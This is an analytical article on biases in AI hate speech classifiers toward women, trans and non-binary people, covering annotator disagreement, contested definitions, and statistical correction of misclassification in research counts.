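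Testing a version of each template about men would help to show why models miss abuse of women. If a model also failed to flag "I really can't stand men like you", the cause would probably be that words for men and women are so often used to refer to individuals. If it flagged that sentence, the problem would be specific to women.

### What a definition changed

The models may have missed abuse of women because the prompt did not say that sex was a protected characteristic. Wang and Song tested this by adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which covers abuse of a protected group or of its members "for being a part of that group" and lists sex among the protected characteristics.

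With the definition, Hy4's gap for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, while GLM's hardly changed. Neither of the two larger changes was statistically significant, but the intervals are wide enough to include a real improvement of about four points for each model. The definition may therefore have narrowed the gap, though it did not close it.

The models often cited the definition when explaining why they let abuse through. DeepSeek still let through the threat to murder a woman, now explaining that it did not target her for belonging to a protected group. This reading of the definition is defensible, but DeepSeek did not apply it to the same threat against any of the other six groups.

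The definition widened Hy4's gap for immigrants from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The definition lists national or ethnic origin but not immigration status, and Hy4 missed 13 statements that it had caught before, with the explanation that immigrants were not on the list. A platform that writes its rules as a list of protected characteristics therefore has to check how a model classifies statements about groups that the list covers only by implication.

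The study tested four models on short artificial sentences in English, using one definition. Wang and Song conclude that the weakness is structural because it appears in both the older BERT classifiers and current language models. They also cite earlier work that found it in OpenAI's GPT-3.5. But MiniMax had almost no gap, so a language model can evidently avoid the weakness. The audit included no current models from American companies, so it is unknown whether they avoid it too.

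### Why the false-alarm gaps shrank

The audit's results differed for harmless statements. On the full HateCheck suite, GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of those about Black people and at most 3.6% for any other group. Eight of the 13 false alarms about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the suite includes for only some groups. On identical templates, GLM's excess false-alarm rate for Black people was 3.6 percentage points (interval 0.2 to 7.8), and most other gaps disappeared. False alarms about gay people also came mainly from reclaimed slurs and harmless words that look like slurs.

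Current models can misclassify a community's own language even when they treat neutral mentions of each group alike. Some test suites cannot detect this error. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten languages, omits reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalents.

Other false alarms affected every group about equally. MiniMax flagged 27 of the 173 sentences that quote hate speech to condemn it. Its explanations mentioned the quotation marks but still gave the quoted words as the reason for flagging. Someone who quotes abuse to report it could have the post removed, whichever group the abuse targets.

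### Better protected than whom?

Other audits seem to show that classifiers protect women well. In *Danger in the Machine*, a brief for the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, Rozado (2023) tested OpenAI's moderation filter as it was in January 2023. He combined 356 negative adjectives with 19 sentence templates to make 6,764 statements about each group. The filter gave much higher hate scores to statements about women than to the same statements about men.

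Rozado argues that the filter usually protected groups that the political left regards as disadvantaged, though he notes exceptions such as old people and poor people. Under a rule that protects people on the basis of sex, identical attacks on men and women should receive the same label, but his test does not show which label that should be, because nobody judged whether each statement was hateful. He also reports average scores, which do not show how often the filter's verdict changed.

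His results are compatible with Wang and Song's. In his ranking of 78 terms, "women" comes 21st and "men" 51st, while disabled, Black, gay and transgender people and Muslims all rank above women. Wang and Song compared women with six groups, including these five. A filter can therefore protect women better than men but less well than other minorities, and an audit that makes only one of these comparisons will detect only one of these differences.

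In Hartmann and colleagues' 2024 tests of five commercial services, every service distinguished toxic from harmless reader comments better when the comments concerned women than when they concerned LGBTQIA+ people. But the comments about each group were different, and a service could score well partly by not flagging harmless comments just because they contained the word "woman", which is different from catching hatred of women.

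Results for one system are also a poor guide to another. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems: moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, four general-purpose language models and Perspective. Across 125 groups, the systems differed systematically in where they separated acceptable from hateful speech. According to PsyPost's *AI hate speech detectors show major inconsistencies new study reveals*, Mistral's tools gave the highest hate scores on average, while GPT-4o and Perspective were more restrained.

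The systems also disagreed about slurs in friendly sentences. The Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech* describes tests with sentences that call a group "great people" but use a slur to name it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated the slur as harmful, whereas other systems gave more weight to the positive message. A platform that switches suppliers may therefore change which groups it protects without changing its rules. These results are from 2025, and the companies have since released newer models.

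### Abuse that depends on who someone is

The language models in Wang and Song's audit could detect hatred of trans people when a sentence named the group and insulted it, but much transphobia does neither of these things. *Beyond the Binary*, a study by Talas, Leigh and Hutchings of a harassment forum with 17 million posts, describes two common forms. Misgendering is referring to a trans person as a gender that is not theirs, and deadnaming is using the name they had before transition. Forum users often deadnamed their targets and encouraged one another to misgender them.

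Misgendering and deadnaming don't require an offensive word. "He was late again" is an ordinary remark about a man, but it is misgendering if it refers to a trans woman. A deadname looks like any other name, so a classifier would need the target's former name to recognize it. Whether every such remark counts as hate speech is disputed, but a platform that prohibits misgendering or deadnaming cannot enforce its rules from the words alone.

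People have the same difficulty. In *TIDEs*, a dataset for detecting transphobia, Lameiro, Dunagan and colleagues (2025) describe a post whose author wonders why people call someone a girl when "he looks like a guy". One annotator thought the post misgendered a trans woman, and another thought it defended a trans man against people misgendering him. The text fits both readings, but the team eventually labeled it transphobic because the post's author judged someone's gender by their appearance in both cases.

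Talas and colleagues also compared Perspective's scores with their own judgments of 1,565 forum posts, not all of them about trans people. Posts they considered toxic or abusive tended to score higher, but many of these scored very low. Missing context is one possible cause. Another is that Perspective processes only the first 501 characters of a post, while the forum's posts average more than 1,000, so the scores did not reflect the end of many posts.

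### Hostility in the language of concern

Even comments that are openly about trans people can rely on insinuation rather than insults. Channon and Mathieson (2025), in *Automated Detection of Mainstreamed Transphobic Content on YouTube*, studied comments on the channels of five commentators known for transphobic content. Many commenters presented themselves as worried parents or said they were only asking questions. The researchers built a classifier for such language by labeling 5,450 comments by hand, using a broad definition that includes disapproval of people for being trans.

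The classifier flagged 7,965 of 49,005 comments. The most common theme was children, including claims that gender-affirming care is abuse, followed by definitions of "woman" that exclude trans women. Explicitly transphobic terms appeared in only about 150 comments, or less than 2% of those flagged, so a word list would have missed nearly all the rest.

That share probably understates how often people write such terms. The researchers collected comments still on YouTube, and they acknowledge that the platform may already have removed cruder ones. Commenters may also have chosen milder words to avoid removal.

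The classifier's F1 score was 0.922, which would be excellent for such a subtle task. But Channon and Mathieson do not explain in the article's main text which comments produced this score, and the 49,005 comments include the 5,450 used for training. They also report that the classifier tended to flag any comment about trans people. The figure of 7,965 is therefore a poor estimate of how many comments were transphobic.

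A classifier can also score high while missing many attacks, because the hardest cases are not labeled as attacks. While labeling, the researchers recognized some comments as transphobic only because they knew the video. For example, a commenter might call the person on screen "crazy" or use the wrong pronoun. The researchers could not label such a comment transphobic because the text alone did not show whom it was about. A classifier that let it through would therefore be scored as correct.

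### A dataset labeled by trans and non-binary people

TIDEs is more carefully labeled. It contains 3,479 posts from YouTube, Reddit, Tumblr and Truth Social, of which 1,572 are transphobic. Two trans or non-binary annotators labeled each post. They disagreed on 543 posts, or about 16%, and discussed each one until they reached a decision.

Lameiro and colleagues chose the four platforms to cover different kinds of hostility. They took right-wing posts from Truth Social, and from Tumblr they took posts by trans-exclusionary radical feminists, who do not accept trans women as women. Some of these feminists use abbreviations that outsiders may not recognize, such as "TIM" ("trans-identified male"). Others write "males" when they mean trans women, which makes an attack on trans women hard to distinguish from a complaint about men.

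The researchers trained two classifiers on 80% of the posts and tested them on 10%. One was a logistic regression that used only word counts, and the other was a fine-tuned version of DeBERTa, a language model similar to BERT. For comparison, they ran Perspective with a threshold of 0.1 instead of the usual 0.7, because Perspective performed best at 0.1.

Perspective's published precision and recall appear to be swapped. The scores of the two trained classifiers imply that about 51% of the test posts were transphobic. At that share, Perspective's toxicity figures as printed would give an accuracy of about 76%, but swapping them gives 63%, the accuracy the paper reports. The same correction also fits Perspective's identity-attack score. The table uses the corrected figures and estimates the false alarms from them.

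| Classifier | Transphobic posts caught | Other posts wrongly flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, toxicity | 91% | about 66% | 0.72 |
| Perspective, identity attack | 80% | about 39% | 0.74 |
| Logistic regression | 70% | about 11% | 0.77 |
| DeBERTa | 74% | about 10% | 0.81 |

Perspective caught most of the transphobic posts, but it did so by flagging most posts, including about two thirds of those that were not transphobic. The figures as printed wrongly imply that it flagged posts sparingly and missed 41% of the transphobic ones. With a normal threshold, it would wrongly flag fewer posts but miss more abuse.

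DeBERTa is much more selective but still misses about a quarter of transphobic posts. Lameiro and colleagues take its advantage over the word counter as a sign that some transphobia is too covert to detect from individual words. This is plausible, but the test set has only about 350 posts, so the difference in accuracy, 0.82 against 0.79, amounts to about ten posts.

DeBERTa did worst on Reddit and YouTube, where it missed the most transphobic posts. Many posts from these sites are replies to a video or another user, so missing context may partly explain this. The researchers recommend further work before anyone uses the model to remove or hide posts. If one post in a hundred on a platform were transphobic and the error rates stayed the same, the model would wrongly flag about 13 posts for every transphobic post it caught.

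### When the detector learns the word "transgender"

Training a classifier to catch more transphobia can recreate the identity-term bias that makes older tools flag harmless posts. Lameiro and colleagues found their Truth Social posts by searching for "transgender", and Truth Social had the highest share of transphobic posts of the four platforms. As a result, the word is far more common in the transphobic posts in TIDEs (a count of 895) than in the others (152), as Przyłuska and Biesaga (2026) report in *Employing Neo-Psychometric Natural Language Processing in Classification of Anti-Trans Social Media Posts*. No other word is as informative about the label. A model trained on these posts could learn to flag the word itself, as the YouTube classifier may have done.

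Przyłuska and Biesaga tried to avoid this by giving their classifiers less information. They took statements from psychological questionnaires on sexism, beliefs about gender and attitudes toward trans people, and gave the classifiers only scores for how similar each post was to each statement. When the researchers removed all the statements about trans people, the best classifier's average F1 score was still 0.76, so the statements about men and women in general provided most of the information it needed.

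This does not prove that the bias is gone. A post containing "transgender" may resemble statements about gender because of that word alone, whether or not the post is hostile. The study does not compare false alarms on harmless posts with and without the word, which would test for the bias directly.

Supportive speech may also be easier to recognize than hostile speech. *Characterizing Network Structure of Anti-Trans Actors on TikTok* used Llama 3, a language model from Meta, to sort videos by their attitude toward trans people, and gave it labeled examples to compare with each video. Przyłuska and Biesaga report that the model's F1 score was 0.83 for supportive videos but only 0.48 for hostile ones. Part of that difference could come from how common each kind was in the test data.

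## Who decides what counts as hateful

A classifier's error rate measures how often its output differs from the labels people gave the posts. If those people had judged the posts differently, different outputs from the same classifier would count as errors.

### Five annotators, one label

Suppose five annotators read a post that calls trans women "confused men". Two of the annotators are transgender and mark it as hateful, while the other three mark it as harmless. By majority vote, the post enters the dataset as harmless, so a classifier that flags it is scored as producing a false positive. If the researchers publish only the majority label, people who use the dataset cannot tell that the vote was three to two or that the transgender annotators were outvoted.

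Most datasets would give transgender annotators even less influence. If 1% of annotators are transgender and a company randomly assigns five annotators to each post, about 95% of posts will have no transgender annotator. About one post in 100,000 will have the three needed for a majority.

*Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, counts 48 that settle disagreements among annotators by simple majority, 27 that bring in extra annotators, eight that hold meetings and nine that discard the disputed posts. More than half of the datasets give no information about who the annotators were, and only six report their sexual orientation.

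Other ways of combining the same judgments can reverse the result. The scale might run from 0 to 4, with 1 meaning "slightly toxic". If the two transgender annotators rate the post 3 and the other three rate it 0, the average is 1.2 and the post counts as toxic.

*Web(er) of Hate* distinguishes prescriptive guidelines, which ask annotators to apply a given rule, from descriptive ones, which ask for their own view. Settling labels by vote makes more sense under prescriptive guidelines, where a dissenting label may be a mistake, than under descriptive ones, where it is part of what the researchers wanted to record.

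Keeping all five labels does not solve the problem by itself. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) points out that a program trained to give one answer per post still learns the view of the largest group, because that minimizes its total error. The paper cites earlier work in which a toxicity classifier's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.73 when the test accounted for annotators outside the majority.

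### Do members of the targeted group judge differently?

Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, had three pools of American raters judge the same 25,500 comments from Civil Comments. One pool identified as LGBTQ, one as African American and the control pool as neither. A third of the comments mentioned LGBTQ people and a third mentioned African Americans. Five raters from each pool judged each comment, producing 382,500 annotations.

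The table shows the odds that a control rater applied a label, relative to each of the other pools. A value below 1 means control raters were less likely to apply the label.

| Label | Relative to LGBTQ raters | Relative to African American raters |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.96 | 0.99 (not significant) |
| Identity attack | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Insult | 0.93 | 1.07 |
| Profanity | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Threat | 0.82 | 0.71 |

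Most of these differences are small. If control raters marked 10% of comments as toxic, LGBTQ raters would mark about 10.4%.

The pools disagreed much more about particular comments. On 12.5% of comments, the average ratings of LGBTQ and control raters differed by at least one point on a four-point toxicity scale. Of these, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with 49% of the comments on which the averages were equal. All five LGBTQ raters and none of the control raters found a comment toxic that called homosexuality a deviation from normal human behavior. Four of the five control raters, and none of the LGBTQ raters, objected to "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family."

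Control raters found more of the disputed comments toxic than LGBTQ raters did (6.6% versus 5.3%). Goyal and colleagues present these figures as shares of the disputed comments, but they make sense only as shares of all comments. When two averages on this scale differ by a full point, at least one of them is "unsure" or worse, so nearly every disputed comment must have been rated toxic by one pool or the other.

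Identity does not explain all of the 12.5%, because two groups of five raters from the same pool would also differ by a point on some comments. But the screening may have lowered the figure. Raters had to give the expected answer to at least 75% of test questions, which could have excluded people with unusual views.

Outsiders were again often the stricter judges in a newer dataset, *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), which collected three in-group and three out-group ratings for each of 6,822 posts about eight groups. The two sides disagreed on 27.5% of the posts, and outsiders rated posts about LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than in-group members did. The posts came from ToxiGen and were written by a language model. The researchers asked whether each post would be toxic to the group it was about, so outsiders had to guess how its members would react.

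### What annotators believe

People who share an identity can hold very different beliefs. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their own attitudes. Five posts were hostile to Black people, five were harmless and written in African American English, and five contained swearing but no slurs.

Beliefs predicted the ratings of the anti-Black posts far better than identity did. Participants who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated these posts less racist, with a correlation of −0.57, or about a third of the variation in ratings. Those who thought hate speech does serious harm rated them more racist (a correlation of 0.53). Women gave higher ratings than men, but that gap corresponds to only about 3% of the variation. Black and white participants did not differ significantly in how racist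 they found the posts, although Black participants found them slightly more offensive.

The researchers then had 173 people rate 571 posts, with six raters per post, as in an ordinary dataset. They again found that people with more racist beliefs were less likely to object to anti-Black posts. Conservative raters also scored posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist.

Traditionalism was the best predictor of how offensive annotators found swearing, with a correlation of 0.25. Annotators with traditional values would probably mark more of the friendly profanity in queer speech as offensive, and a classifier trained on their labels would learn to flag it.

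Sap and colleagues also found that Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people low in them. The difference was just short of statistical significance.

The study was about race, so it does not show how beliefs about gender affect labels for posts about trans people. Annotators' identity may still matter, since *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) linked polarized toxicity labels to annotators' ethnicity in every dataset it tested except the one by Sap and colleagues.

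### When members of a community disagree

*ModelCitizens* recommends in-group labels as the gold standard for toxicity. Christina Chance, one of its researchers, later led *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, a study that casts doubt on this recommendation. She and her colleagues selected 100 posts for each of three slurs: the f-word for gay men, the n-word, and the b-word for women. They recruited 21 annotators through Queer in AI, Black in AI and Women in ML, each from a community that has reclaimed the slur they judged.

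The annotators said whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory, whom it targeted and in what context it appeared. They also said whether they would want a moderation system to report the post as hate speech, first assuming an in-group author and then an out-group author.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

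An alpha of 1 means annotators agree perfectly, and 0 means they agree no more than they would by chance. If half of all answers are "yes", two answers picked at random differ 50% of the time. With an alpha of 0.15, two annotators judging the same post would still differ about 42% of the time.

| Question | f-word | n-word | b-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
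| Is it reclaimed, and in what way? | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Report it if the author is in-group? | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Report it if the author is out-group? | 0.24 | −0.06 | 0.25 |
| Overall | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.21 |

The overall figures appear to be averages across all seven questions, including an optional one on which agreement was close to zero. The questions about reporting matter more for moderation, and agreement on them was mostly a little higher. The negative value for the n-word may be misleading. If annotators would report almost every post containing the word by an outsider, alpha can be near zero even though they nearly always agree.

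Some of the disagreement came from the posts themselves. Several posts with the b-word were about dogs, and some with the f-word were about cigarettes. Two annotators read a joke about women wanting "a lemonade moment" differently because only one took it as a reference to Beyoncé.

In interviews with seven of the annotators, one trans interviewee said they did not reclaim the f-word because they regarded it as a word for cisgender gay men, and therefore as out-group language. The study had counted this person as an insider. Others said their view of a word had changed after they came across reclaimed uses at college or on social media, or learned more about its history. The interviewees who discussed the b-word said that older speakers mostly use it as an insult, while younger ones are more likely to reclaim it.

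The low alphas show that a few members of a community cannot be assumed to represent all of it. They are not evidence that insiders are worse judges than outsiders, because no outsiders labeled the posts. Disagreement is also normal in this kind of work. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports alphas of 0.27 and 0.24 for two general datasets of toxicity and safety ratings.

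The researchers also compared Perspective's identity-attack score for each post with the share of annotators who would report it. The average distances were:

| Assumed author | f-word | n-word | b-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-group | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Out-group | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

Perspective was closer to the out-group reading for two of the three slurs, but the gap is clear only for the n-word. The difference of 0.01 for the f-word means very little. The comparison also assumes that the scores are calibrated probabilities and that an "identity attack" is the same thing as a post people would report as hate speech.

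### Should the targets of abuse set the labels?

The argument for letting affected communities decide what is hateful starts from the definition of toxicity as language likely to make people leave a discussion. Under that definition, toxicity depends on how people react, so someone has to choose whose reactions count.

One argument is that people who regularly face a kind of abuse learn to recognize its hidden forms and know which alarming words are harmless among friends. Goyal and colleagues add that, in fairness, the people most affected by toxicity toward their group should help define it. Because ordinary voting gives small groups almost no influence, the argument concludes that researchers should recruit annotators from the group that a post is about.

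The evidence for the claim about knowledge is mixed. Goyal and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each pool's labels. The one trained on LGBTQ raters' labels had a higher AUC than the one trained on control raters' labels on HateCheck (0.79 against 0.75), but a lower one on Civil Comments (0.87 against 0.90). General raters had labeled the Civil Comments test set, so the lower score may only show that LGBTQ raters disagree with them, and it can't settle whose labels are right.

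The claim about fairness leaves out some of the people affected. When a platform deletes a post, the person who wrote it also has a stake in the decision. That person may be someone outside the targeted group who was wrongly accused of hate, and who would have no say if the group alone controlled the labels.

The main objection is that members of the same community disagree, as the annotators of reclaimed slurs did. Members can also be prejudiced against their own group. The labeling guide for *Characterizing Network Structure of Anti-Trans Actors on TikTok* has a category for anti-trans content by trans and non-binary people. This content often denigrates particular subgroups.

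The people willing to label posts may not be typical. For *Dataset for Identification of Homophobia and Transophobia in Multilingual YouTube Comments* (2021), researchers struggled to find Tamil-speaking annotators, even among Tamils living in Europe and the United States, because many feared that others would assume they were LGBT+. The researchers eventually found volunteers who were LGBT+ or allies.

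This objection refutes the idea that any member can speak for the whole group, but it is a much weaker argument against the claim about fairness. Disagreement within a group about what is hateful is no reason to let outsiders decide, just as disagreement among a town's residents about a new road is no reason to let another town decide.

### Labels that keep the disagreement

Researchers can respond by keeping annotators' disagreement in the data. Gordon and colleagues built a system that predicts how each annotator would rate a new comment, using the text, the annotator's past ratings and the groups the annotator belongs to. They trained it on 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people from a pool of 17,280.

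A moderator then specifies a jury of twelve, for example one with four non-binary members. The system draws 100 juries of that composition from the pool, averages the predicted ratings within each jury and takes the median of the 100 averages. It also shows how individual jurors would have voted, so the moderator can see who disagrees.

The model that predicted individual annotators' ratings was off by 0.61 on average on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that gives everyone the same answer. A version given only annotators' group memberships was off by 0.81. Most of the improvement came from information about individuals, which fits the finding that people in the same group often disagree.

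The researchers asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries for an imaginary platform. In the 16 usable answers, the share of non-binary jurors was 31.5 times as high as in the original dataset, which had very few. On average, the new juries reversed 13.6% of a standard classifier's verdicts. Some of those reversals may have come from the different prediction method rather than the choice of jurors. A fairer comparison would use the same method with a jury that matched the original dataset.

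A jury makes it clear whose judgments the classifier follows, but someone still has to choose the jurors. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a moderator who picks racist jurors will get a racist classifier. The jurors are also simulated, so the system can attribute opinions to people who never read the post. This risk is greatest for small groups because the system has little data about them.

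*AI-UPV at EXIST 2023* (2023) describes two ways of scoring entries in EXIST, a recurring contest in detecting sexism. The "hard" evaluation uses one correct label per post, while the "soft" one takes the annotators' disagreement into account. Entrants have continued to train on soft labels, which reflect that disagreement, most recently for memes, as in *AI Wizards at EXIST 2026* (2026) and *BioSentinel at EXIST 2026* (2026).

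For the post about "confused men", the soft label would be 0.4, because two of the five annotators found it hateful. If a classifier gives the post a probability of q, a common training penalty is

−0.4 × log(q) − 0.6 × log(1 − q)

The penalty is lowest when q is 0.4, so training pushes the classifier toward the annotators' split. If training used the majority label instead, the penalty would be lowest at q = 0, as if no annotator had objected.

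However, a soft label of 0.4 does not show whether the two annotators who objected were the only transgender people in the group or any other two people. A platform also has to turn the probability into a decision, and with a threshold of 0.5, the post stays up, as it would after a majority vote.

### Misgendering and gender-critical speech

Some disagreements are about political and moral questions that no method of counting can resolve. A clear example is the dispute over gender-critical feminism, which holds that people cannot change sex and that women's spaces and legal rights should depend on sex rather than gender identity. Opponents often call its supporters TERFs (trans-exclusionary radical feminists), a term many of those supporters consider a slur. The philosopher Jennifer Saul argues in ThePrint's *Watch your language when you describe anti-trans feminists* that the term is not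 a slur but is misleading because it describes anti-trans activists as feminists.

In *The subtle language of exclusion*, Lu and Jurgens (2022) treat even polite gender-critical statements as a subtle form of transphobic hate speech. They argue that denying that trans women are women marginalizes them and often invalidates their existence. The philosopher Katharine Jenkins calls failure to respect trans people's gender identities a serious harm and links it to oppression and violence. The Online Hate Prevention Institute's *Laugh Reacts to Law and Order* warns that criticism that sounds like "common sense" can be hate presented as reasonable opinion.

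Lawford-Smith (2023), in *Sex Matters*, defends the gender-critical position and argues that its core claims are compatible with trans people's moral equality and their protection from discrimination. In her view, those claims are only that people cannot change sex and that "woman" is not a subjective identity. She also objects that nobody has produced empirical evidence that gender-critical speech causes harm. She accepts that some of what gender-critical people post is probably harmful, and she does not defend all of it.

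This dispute is partly about what words mean. For Lawford-Smith, "trans women are men" is a statement about sex, while many listeners hear a denial of someone's identity. She concedes that the phrase may be harmful speech if they can reasonably hear it that way. The two sides also disagree about whether denying an identity is a harm in itself or critics have to show further effects. Even people who agree that a statement is demeaning can disagree about whether a platform should remove it.

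Abuse comes from both sides of the dispute over gender identity. *Feminism, gender identity and polarization in TikTok and Twitter* (2025) describes an "antiTERF" community on Twitter that used confrontational language and sometimes violent imagery. A dataset that labels only hostility toward trans people cannot show whether a classifier recognizes abuse of gender-critical women.

Researchers often decide what counts as hateful before any annotator reads a post. The instructions in *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (2024) define a woman as anyone who identifies as one, so an attack on a trans woman's gender counts as sexism. The TikTok guide lists trans-exclusionary feminism as a source of anti-trans content. If annotators disagree with these definitions and don't follow them, the researchers will count the resulting labels as mistakes.

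Lu and Jurgens took some of their labels from a block list that trans women and activists had compiled. To train one classifier, they assumed that tweets about gender and trans issues by people on the list were offensive and that similar tweets by others were not. The classifier flagged 92% of the tweets by people on the list, but also about 45% of those by others. Lu and Jurgens acknowledge that a block list can include people who do not hold the view it targets, and they warn against judging a user by a single tweet.

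The definition of hateful speech can change which classifier looks more accurate. Suppose 100 posts about trans people include 20 threats and insults, 30 polite gender-critical statements and 50 harmless posts. A narrow classifier flags only the threats and insults, and a broad one also flags the 30 statements. The broad classifier is more accurate if the definition includes those statements, and the narrow one is more accurate if it doesn't.

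| Classifier | If the 30 statements are hate speech | If they are legitimate opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow (flags 20) | precision 100%, recall 40% | precision 100%, recall 100% |
| Broad (flags 50) | precision 100%, recall 100% | precision 40%, recall 100% |

The definition of hateful determines whether the narrow classifier misses 30 hateful posts or the broad one silences 30 people for their opinions. In a real study, Channon and Mathieson counted disapproval of people for being trans as transphobic, so someone with a narrower definition would regard some of their classifier's correct answers as false alarms. Researchers can avoid taking a side by reporting results for the disputed posts separately.

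A platform has to either remove a post or leave it up. Annotators can help it apply a rule consistently. For *MisgenderMender* (2024), three annotators checked each text for misgendering of a particular person, and they agreed 87.4% of the time. They did not have to decide whether misgendering is hateful, which a platform must do before it can write the rule.

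## How errors distort research on gender and online speech

Researchers who study online speech usually count the posts that a classifier flags and compare the counts between groups of users or between years. Even in a large sample, the errors cancel out only if, in every group, the classifier wrongly flags as many posts as it misses.

### How equal groups come to look different

Suppose two groups of users write 1,000 posts each, and 5% of the posts in each group are toxic. A classifier catches 80% of the toxic posts in both groups, but it wrongly flags 2% of group A's harmless posts and 8% of group B's.

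| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic posts | 50 | 50 |
| Toxic posts flagged | 40 | 40 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 19 | 76 |
| Share of all posts flagged | 5.9% | 11.6% |

Anyone who takes the last row at face value will report that group B is about twice as toxic as group A. The classifier's accuracy of about 94% doesn't reveal the error. More data wouldn't correct it, and a sample of a million posts would only make the false difference look more certain.

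Classification errors can also distort findings about real comments. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) compared Perspective's classifications with human labels on 448,000 comments from news sites. Perspective classified 92% of them correctly, but it was more likely to wrongly flag comments as toxic when the commenters disclosed their race or ethnicity. A statistical model based on Perspective's classifications showed that comments with more likes were slightly less toxic, but this relationship disappeared when the human labels were used instead.

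When classification errors depend on the group, they can produce misleading effects as well as weaken real ones. In one of the simulations by TeBlunthuis and colleagues, such errors gave the uncorrected estimate the wrong sign. Many researchers assume that errors can only weaken a finding, so that any effect they still detect must be real, but this holds only in the simplest case, with one explanatory variable and random errors. TeBlunthuis and colleagues also reviewed 48 published studies that used text classifiers. Of these, 85% reported a measure such as precision or recall, but only one corrected its results for the errors.

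### Correcting the count

Epidemiologists have long had the same problem with medical tests. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and they provided a correction. If p is the true share of toxic posts, the classifier flags

measured share = recall × p + FPR × (1 − p)

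where FPR is the false positive rate. Solving for p gives

p = (measured share − FPR) / (recall − FPR)

The corrected rate is (0.059 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 0.05 for group A and (0.116 − 0.08) / (0.80 − 0.08) = 0.05 for group B, so the correction removes the false difference.

The correction works only with separate error rates for each group. If the researcher used the average false positive rate of 5% for both, the formula would give 1.2% for group A and 8.8% for group B. This would inflate a false twofold difference to a sevenfold one, and the correction would make the result look more trustworthy.

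To get separate rates, people have to label many posts from each group by hand. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, explains how to calculate the uncertainty. With 200 randomly chosen posts from group B, about 10 of them toxic, the corrected estimate would be 5% with a margin of error of about 5.4 percentage points, even if the classifier had scored millions of other posts. With 2,000 labeled posts, the margin would be about 1.7 points.

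A researcher with 2,000 randomly chosen, labeled posts could also ignore the classifier and count the toxic ones, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. The correction is more useful when the labeled posts are not a random sample, for example when they come from an earlier study or when someone deliberately collected many toxic posts to measure recall. But then the error rates must also hold for the new posts, and rates measured on news comments may be badly wrong for tweets between friends.

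The formula divides by zero when a classifier flags harmless and toxic posts at the same rate, as Detoxify nearly did on the reclaimed slurs in QueerReclaimLex. A negative result means that the assumed error rates must be wrong for the posts in question.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues offer a more general method for studies that relate toxicity to several variables at once. It also needs hand-labeled posts, and neither method can correct errors in the hand labels. If annotators mistake friendly swearing by queer users for abuse, the corrected figure will contain the same mistake.

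### Do non-binary users write more toxic tweets?

Dorn and colleagues (2023) reported that Twitter users with non-binary pronouns send and receive tweets that are more toxic than average. They did not have hand-labeled tweets from each group, so they could not correct for differences in classifier error between groups.

The researchers began with more than 2 billion tweets about Covid-19 from January 2020 to November 2021. About 2 million of the people who posted them had pronouns in their profiles. Eight combinations of pronouns were common enough to study. For each combination, the researchers sampled up to 600 users and tried to collect up to 1,000 recent tweets per user. Sampling each combination separately gave them 468 "they/xe" users, whereas a simple random sample of the same size would have included about three.

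The table shows the share of each group's tweets that Detoxify scored as highly toxic (above 0.9) and the share that contained profanity.

| Pronouns in profile | Highly toxic tweets | Tweets with profanity |
|---|---|---|
| she | 2.4% | 17.1% |
| he | 2.8% | 17.1% |
| she/they | 3.9% | 14.9% |
| they | 4.1% | 15.4% |
| he/they | 4.2% | 15.4% |
| she/he/they | 4.7% | 14.6% |
| they/xe | 5.1% | 13.9% |
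| he/they/xe | 5.9% | 14.2% |

According to the paper's text, fewer than 1% of tweets in every group were highly toxic, but these figures from its table contradict that. Typical tweets were harmless in all groups, with a median toxicity score of about 0.001 for "she" and "he" users and about 0.003 for "they/xe" and "he/they/xe" users.

Non-binary users swore less but got higher toxicity scores, which surprised the researchers. They suggested that Detoxify might misread the way queer people write, a problem known as dialect bias. They also concluded that profanity and toxicity scores were unrelated, but their own counts show a strong link. Among "she/they" users, 16% of tweets with profanity were scored as highly toxic, compared with about 2% of those without.

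Even so, the amount of swearing can't explain the gap between groups. Among "he/they/xe" users, 25% of tweets with profanity were highly toxic. Among "she" users, that share would be at most 14% even if all their highly toxic tweets contained profanity. Either the groups swear in different ways, for example by swearing at people more or less often, or Detoxify scores similar swearing differently.

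The data fit both explanations. Suppose that Detoxify catches 80% of toxic tweets in every group and that 1% of tweets by both "she" and "he/they/xe" users are toxic. False positive rates of 1.6% and 5.2% would then produce the measured 2.4% and 5.9%. But if the false positive rate were 1.6% for both groups, the same measurements would mean that 1% of tweets by "she" users and 5.5% of tweets by "he/they/xe" users are toxic.

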